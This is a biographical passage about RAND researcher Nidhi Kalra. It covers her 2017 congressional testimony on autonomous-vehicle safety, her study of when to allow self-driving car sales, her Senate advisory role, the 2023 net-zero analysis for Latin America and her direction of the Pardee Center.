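She therefore recommended pilot studies to give the cars experience without putting many people at risk. The studies would start at low speeds, on well-maintained routes and in good weather, and expand as the cars proved safe. She also wanted companies to share driving data, so that each could improve its cars by learning from the others' mistakes. In the rest of her testimony, she suggested that governments encourage shared autonomous vehicles for people who are old, disabled or poor, and use measures such as congestion charges to stop cheaper travel from clogging the roads.

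On 14 February 2017 Kalra testified before the House Energy and Commerce subcommittee on digital commerce and consumer protection. In her testimony, *Challenges and Approaches to Realizing Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Kalra, 2017), she examined a finding by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, that Teslas with the Autopilot driving system had 40% fewer airbag-deploying crashes than earlier Teslas. The agency had not said how many miles either group had driven, so nobody could tell whether the difference was due to chance.

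She was more hopeful about Tesla's "shadow mode", in which the software makes driving decisions but does not carry them out. Engineers then compare those decisions with what the human driver did. A large fleet could gather enough comparisons in weeks or months, without exposing anyone to the software's mistakes. Somebody would still have to show that the method was sound. One difficulty is that the human is driving, so the software never has to deal with the consequences of its decisions.

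Her main historical example was the airbag. In 1977 NHTSA expected airbags to save about 9,000 lives a year. They saved 8,369 in total between 1987 and 2001, though most cars had none for many of those years. Later they saved 2,000 to 3,000 a year. They fell short partly because far more people began wearing seat belts than anyone had predicted. Airbags also killed 291 people between 1990 and mid-2008, many of them children, small women or elderly people, mainly because regulators had required enough force to protect an unbelted man. Kalra concluded that early safety estimates deserve modest trust, and that a technology can save lives overall while making some people less safe.

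She recommended a national framework with stages, similar to drug approval. A controlled demonstration could have a lower safety threshold than sale to the general public, and independent experts would validate the tests used for each threshold. She said NHTSA would probably have to develop the framework, because states acting separately would create inconsistent rules and few had the technical expertise.

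The third hearing, on 18 May 2017, was before the House Appropriations subcommittee on transportation and housing. Congress was considering letting manufacturers sell up to 100,000 vehicles a year that did not meet existing federal design standards, instead of 2,500 per exemption. In *Challenges and Approaches to Realizing Autonomous Vehicle Safety and Mobility Benefits*, Kalra (2017) called so large an increase risky and proposed starting with a smaller number, then raising the cap after the cars had proved safe in use.

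How much regulators could learn from the first phase depends on its size. If 2,500 cars drove 12,000 miles each in a year, they would cover 30 million miles. Over that distance, human drivers would injure about 23 people and kill 0.3 on average, so regulators could detect a large difference in injuries but would learn almost nothing about deaths.

The national framework was slow to come. The Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2025) found that manufacturers still disagreed about design standards and that their varied approaches made uniform evaluation difficult. In February 2026 Jeff Farrah, head of the industry's trade association, asked a Senate committee for a comprehensive federal policy in his testimony, *Hit the Road, Mac*.

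### The cost of waiting

At the hearings, Kalra had said that Americans disagreed about how safe the cars should be before going on sale. She and Groves, her colleague from the Lima study, took up that question in *The Enemy of Good* (2017). They compared a policy that allows autonomous vehicles to be sold once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with policies that wait until they are 75% or 90% safer.

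Kalra and Groves's computer model estimates road deaths each year based on how quickly people switch to autonomous vehicles, how quickly the vehicles improve, whether they change how much people drive, and how the safety of ordinary cars changes. They ran it in 500 scenarios, much as in an RDM study. In the long term, waiting never led to fewer deaths. At best the totals were similar, and in some scenarios waiting led to more than half a million additional deaths.

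RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of the scenarios. In the first, the cars go on sale in 2020, when they are 10% safer than human drivers. They become about 90% safer by 2035, account for 80% of all miles by 2060, and have saved 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the second, regulators hold the cars back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect. Buyers trust them more, so they reach 80% of miles in 30 years instead of 40, but they have saved only 580,000 lives by 2070.

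Kalra and Groves emphasise that self-driving cars improve faster once they are on the road, but in this pair of scenarios the early cars become nearly perfect at most five years before the late ones. Most of the difference between the scenarios must come from the 20-year head start in replacing human drivers, which takes decades in either case. The first cars save few people. If they did a tenth of the driving and were 10% safer than human drivers, they would prevent about 1% of deaths, or some 370 a year at the 2016 level.

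The most obvious objection is that people may not tolerate the early crashes, and Kalra accepted this. She told RAND that a backlash against a crash, even one involving a relatively safe autonomous vehicle, "could grind the industry to a halt" and possibly cause the greatest loss of life of all. She said the right threshold was probably somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect, which is more cautious than the study's numbers alone would support.

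RAND's account gives no probability for such a backlash, but the two scenarios show how likely it would have to be to justify waiting. If a backlash wiped out all the lives saved by an early launch, and a late launch carried no such risk, selling the cars early would still save more lives on average as long as the chance of a backlash was below about 47%. In scenarios where early and late launches save similar numbers of lives, even a small chance would favour waiting. Public trust was still low years later. A survey cited by the Progressive Policy Institute found that 13% of US drivers would trust riding in a self-driving vehicle and 61% would be afraid to.

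When the study came out, Kalra's spouse was co-founder and president of Nuro, a company developing autonomous vehicles. RAND disclosed this and said that neither he nor his employers had influenced the report. Kalra had told the Senate about the connection a year earlier.

A regulator who adopted the 10% threshold would still have to know when a car had reached it. The 100-car fleet would have to drive about 51 billion miles, which would take more than 2,000 years, to show a 10% improvement in the death rate by the formula in *Driving to safety*. A 90% improvement would be much easier to confirm, but Kalra and Groves acknowledged that there was no accepted way to tell whether a car had met either standard before it was in wide use.

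## Senate adviser, climate researcher and center director, 2017 to 2026

In early 2017, while she was still testifying to Congress about self-driving cars, Kalra took charge of a new RAND office in the San Francisco Bay Area. RAND wanted the office to be a hub for research on technology, innovation and public policy. In a RAND interview that March, *Innovation in the Bay Area* (2017), she noted that RAND, like local companies, was already studying drones, cybersecurity and virtual medicine. She hoped to combine RAND's research with those companies' expertise to make better policy.

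She wanted the office to work on more than technology. RAND also studied inequality, drug policy, water and transport, all of which mattered in the region. She gave her own calculation of how far self-driving cars would have to drive to prove their safety as an example of a suitable project, because she saw asking such hard questions as part of innovation. RAND's biography lists the office among her past posts without dates.

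### The Senate year

In 2018 Kalra was senior technology policy adviser to Kamala Harris, then a senator for California. RAND's biography gives only her title and the year. *Kamala Harris' Views On Tech Policy, As Told By Her Senate Record* (Miller, 2024) lists 53 technology-related bills and joint resolutions that Harris introduced or cosponsored between 2017 and 2021, about ten of them from 2018.

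Harris introduced two of that year's bills herself. The Quantum Computing Research Act, introduced in June, would have required the Department of Defense to set up a consortium on quantum information science. The Mental Health Telemedicine Expansion Act, introduced in December, would have extended coverage under Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older Americans, to certain mental health services provided remotely. Neither bill had a cosponsor.

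Harris also cosponsored other senators' bills. The AI in Government Act would have created a laboratory to advise federal agencies on using new technologies, and the Secure Elections Act would have made the Department of Homeland Security mainly responsible for sharing information about cyberattacks on elections. Others dealt with quantum research, instructions for 3D-printed guns, and tax credits for electric cars. She also cosponsored a resolution to restore net neutrality, the rules that stop internet providers from favouring some traffic over the rest. It passed the Senate by 52 votes to 47 in May 2018 but did not advance in the House.

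Miller does not cover the senator's letters to agencies and companies, and neither Miller nor RAND says that Kalra worked on any of the bills. None of the 2018 bills on the list is about self-driving cars, Kalra's best-known subject, but Miller did not search for vehicle-related terms.

### Net zero in Latin America and the Caribbean

RAND now describes Kalra's research as mainly about climate change, including how countries can plan to cut their emissions, and about tools for making decisions under deep uncertainty. In December 2023, the Inter-American Development Bank published a report that combines the two subjects, *The benefits and costs of reaching net zero emissions in Latin America* (Kalra, Molina-Perez and Syme, 2023). Groves and others had already used robust decision making to examine Costa Rica's plan for net-zero emissions, and estimated a net benefit of about $41 billion. The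 2023 report applied the method to 18 countries.

Edmundo Molina-Perez had worked with Kalra on the Lima study. The nine other authors include Adrien Vogt-Schilb of the Bank and Richard Baron, head of the 2050 Pathways Platform, which helps countries plan long-term emission cuts. RAND and Tecnológico de Monterrey, a private Mexican university, worked with the Bank and the Platform on this study. The Bank and the European Climate Foundation paid for it.

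Reaching net zero means cutting greenhouse gas emissions as far as possible and offsetting the rest, for example by growing forests. The authors asked how Latin America and the Caribbean could do this by 2050 and also end up better off. The region produces less than a tenth of the world's emissions, so many people argue that richer countries should make most of the cuts. The authors answered that the usual path of development is itself expensive because of crashes, congestion and dirty air. To test that claim fairly, they left the value of avoided climate damage out of their calculation.

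They built an open-source computer model called SiSePuede, a name that plays on the Spanish for "yes, it can be done". It covers agriculture and land use, industry, buildings, transport, waste, and energy production. Its accounting follows a scheme that researchers first developed for transport, which can be written as

E = Σ A × Sᵢ × Iᵢ × Fᵢ,

where *A* is the amount of an activity, Sᵢ the share of it done in one particular way, Iᵢ the energy that way uses per unit, and Fᵢ the emissions per unit of that energy. In an invented country, people travel 100 billion kilometres a year, 60% of it by car. If cars use 2 megajoules per kilometre travelled and the fuel emits 70 grams of carbon dioxide per megajoule, driving produces 8.4 million tonnes a year. Cutting the cars' share to 40% and their energy use to 1.5 megajoules halves that, to 4.2 million. Switching the remaining cars to electricity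 can bring the total close to zero, but only if the power stations are clean.

The model compares every strategy with a baseline called Traditional Development, in which the region follows its historical pattern of more cars, more beef and more cleared forest. Under this baseline, emissions rise from 4.1 billion tonnes in 2020 to 6.9 billion in 2050. The other strategies draw on more than 50 changes, divided into three groups. Incremental Improvements include better energy efficiency, higher farm yields and sanitation. Supply-Side Solutions include renewable power and cleaner fuels for industry and freight. Changing Consumption includes eating less beef, using more public transport and driving electric cars. The All Actions strategy combines all three groups.

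| Strategy, at full strength | Emissions in 2050 (billion tonnes) | Net benefit, 2025–2050 | Net benefit to the sectors alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Traditional Development | 6.9 | baseline | baseline |
| Incremental Improvements | 4.5 | $1.8 trillion | $1.0 trillion |
| Supply-Side Solutions | 4.4 | −$0.2 trillion | −$0.4 trillion |
| Changing Consumption | 1.9 | $1.4 trillion | $0.2 trillion |
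| All Actions | below zero, from 2040 | $2.7 trillion | $0.7 trillion |

The last column leaves out cleaner air, better health and safety, and the services that forests provide, which mostly benefit the public. These make up about $2 trillion of the gain from All Actions. The $2.7 trillion is net of about $1.3 trillion in extra investment. All these sums use a discount rate of 7% a year, which is high for a climate study and means that a dollar saved 25 years from now counts as about 18 cents. A lower rate would probably make the strategies look better, since much of the spending comes before the savings.

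Supply-Side Solutions lose money because electric lorries and factories need more power, and the region has to build the plants and grid to supply it. On their own, these changes leave the energy sector about $640 billion worse off. If the rest of the economy also becomes more efficient, the sector can switch to renewables and come out about $500 billion ahead.

The table also shows that the sectors would be about $0.3 trillion better off under Incremental Improvements than under All Actions, although Incremental Improvements would leave about two thirds of the baseline's 2050 emissions in place. All Actions, which reaches net zero, comes out ahead only when the public benefits are counted. Kalra and colleagues therefore look to governments to pass some of those benefits on to the people who bear the costs, for example through fuel taxes, subsidies for clean technology and cash transfers.

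### When net zero does not pay

Dialogue Earth's *Net zero could bring trillions in benefits to Latin America and Caribbean*, an opinion article presenting the study, leads with the $2.7 trillion. That figure depends on making every change at full strength and on one set of assumptions about the future. The report calls All Actions probably too ambitious. Its more useful results come from two sets of about 1,000 simulations.

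In the first set, the team kept the assumptions about the future fixed and varied how far the region carried out each change, from not at all to the maximum. Fewer than 1% of these strategies reached net zero by 2050. Four changes explained about three quarters of the differences in emissions: ending deforestation, shifting from beef to other foods, producing electricity and hydrogen from renewables, and running transport on them. If *x* is the average strength of these four, from 0 to 1, the line that best fits the results is

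emissions in 2050 = 3.83 − 4.48*x* billion tonnes,

which reaches zero when *x* is about 0.85.

(The report also states that 90% of strategies with all four changes at half strength or more reach net zero. About one strategy in sixteen should meet that condition, so this does not fit with a success rate below 1% overall. The authors may have used a looser definition of net zero for the higher figure.)

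The second set tested a strategy called Critical Actions, which carries out those four changes at between half and full strength and everything else at a quarter strength or more. The team paired each version with a different future, varying the demand for things such as beef and car travel, how well each change worked, and what it cost or saved. Of the 984 runs that finished, 45% ended within half a billion tonnes of zero in 2050, 13% went further below zero, and 42% missed the target. Half a billion tonnes is about an eighth of what the region emits now, so some of the successful runs still leave a good deal to offset.

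Most of the failed runs involved land. If pastures support fewer cattle than expected, ranchers need more land for the same amount of beef. If forests absorb less carbon, the region needs more forest to offset the same emissions. Climate change could make both problems worse. A stronger effort on deforestation and diet offered the best protection. When those two changes were at 80% strength or more, about 85% of the runs succeeded. At that strength, the region would produce and eat much less beef than in the baseline, with a cut equal to 40% of domestic demand for meat.

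The economic results were more robust. The median net benefit was $1 trillion, and only 38 of the 984 runs ended in a net cost, though as in the water studies that share is not a probability. The researchers looked for conditions common to these 38 runs but found none they could summarise. Deeper cuts were not associated with smaller benefits. In many futures, however, the sectors themselves had a net cost, even when the public gained far more than the sectors lost.

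The simulations do not capture every uncertainty. SiSePuede does not calculate how prices respond. For example, if the region burns less oil and oil becomes cheaper, giving it up saves less money. The team also had to estimate many values for countries with missing data. The baseline is not a forecast. At least ten countries in the region have net-zero targets and solar power keeps getting cheaper, so the region would probably get some of the benefits without any new strategy.

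The largest doubt is political, because the team treated the strength of each change as a choice for governments and did not study which policies would bring it about. The 984 runs therefore do not account for uncertainty about whether Brazil can stop deforestation or whether ranchers will accept a smaller market for beef. The report supports the claim that the region as a whole could reach net zero and gain from it, but provides much less evidence that the region will do so.

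Results also differed widely between countries. In Brazil, which has vast forests, about 90% of the Critical Actions runs reached net zero or below. In the Dominican Republic none did, and even All Actions was not enough, because the country has little land for new forest and gets more of its emissions from power and industry. Hardly any runs reached net zero in Mexico either. All three countries still gained economically in nearly every run. The Dominican government therefore has good reason to make most of these changes, but it would need a different plan to reach net zero within its own territory.

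### The Pardee Center and the present posts

Kalra has also served as a commissioner for California 100, a statewide initiative to develop a vision and strategy for the state's next century.

By July 2026 she was directing the Pardee Center alongside her research and teaching posts at RAND. Frederick S. Pardee, a former RAND staff member, made the center possible with a $5 million pledge in 2001. RAND's *Pardee Center for Longer Range Global Policy and the Future Human Condition* describes it as a laboratory for new methods for making decisions under deep uncertainty. The center funds early research on these methods, helps start projects that use them, and spreads them inside and outside RAND. Its current work covers climate change, ways of involving people in decisions, and policy analysis for complex systems.

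It does this on a small budget. When RAND advertised for a director in late 2025, the center's endowment paid for about one person-year of work annually. The center's funds covered 35% to 40% of the director's time, for research, outreach, finding new work and running the center. If that share comes out of the one person-year, a little over 60% is left for the director to distribute among colleagues. The budget is far too small for a study like the net-zero report, which had twelve authors, so the center has to use its money to start work that other funders will continue.

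RAND therefore advertised for someone who could raise money as well as do research. The director also trains junior staff, organises conferences and workshops, keeps in touch with researchers abroad who use the same methods, and spends the rest of their time on other RAND projects. The management role is for a fixed term, but the accompanying research job is a regular one. The advertisement does not give the length of the term.

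RAND planned to start reviewing applications on 1 December 2025, so Kalra probably took over between then and July 2026. RAND's biography of her gives no date. Lempert was director before her, and an undated profile on The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public, still lists him as director.

The Pardee Center belongs to RAND's Global and Emerging Risks division, which studies threats to civilisation and global security, including climate change, advanced biotechnology, artificial intelligence and rivalry between great powers. Matan Chorev, a specialist in national security and foreign policy, became the division's head in March 2026, according to RAND (2026). RAND's job description for that post, *Vice President and Director, Global and Emerging Risks Research Division*, lists the center among the division's "method centers", separate from the research centers on particular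 subjects.

Two of those research centers work on artificial intelligence. RAND lists Sella Nevo as director of the center on AI, security and technology, and Joel Predd as director of the center on the geopolitics of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Kalra's biography does not name AI among her current research subjects.
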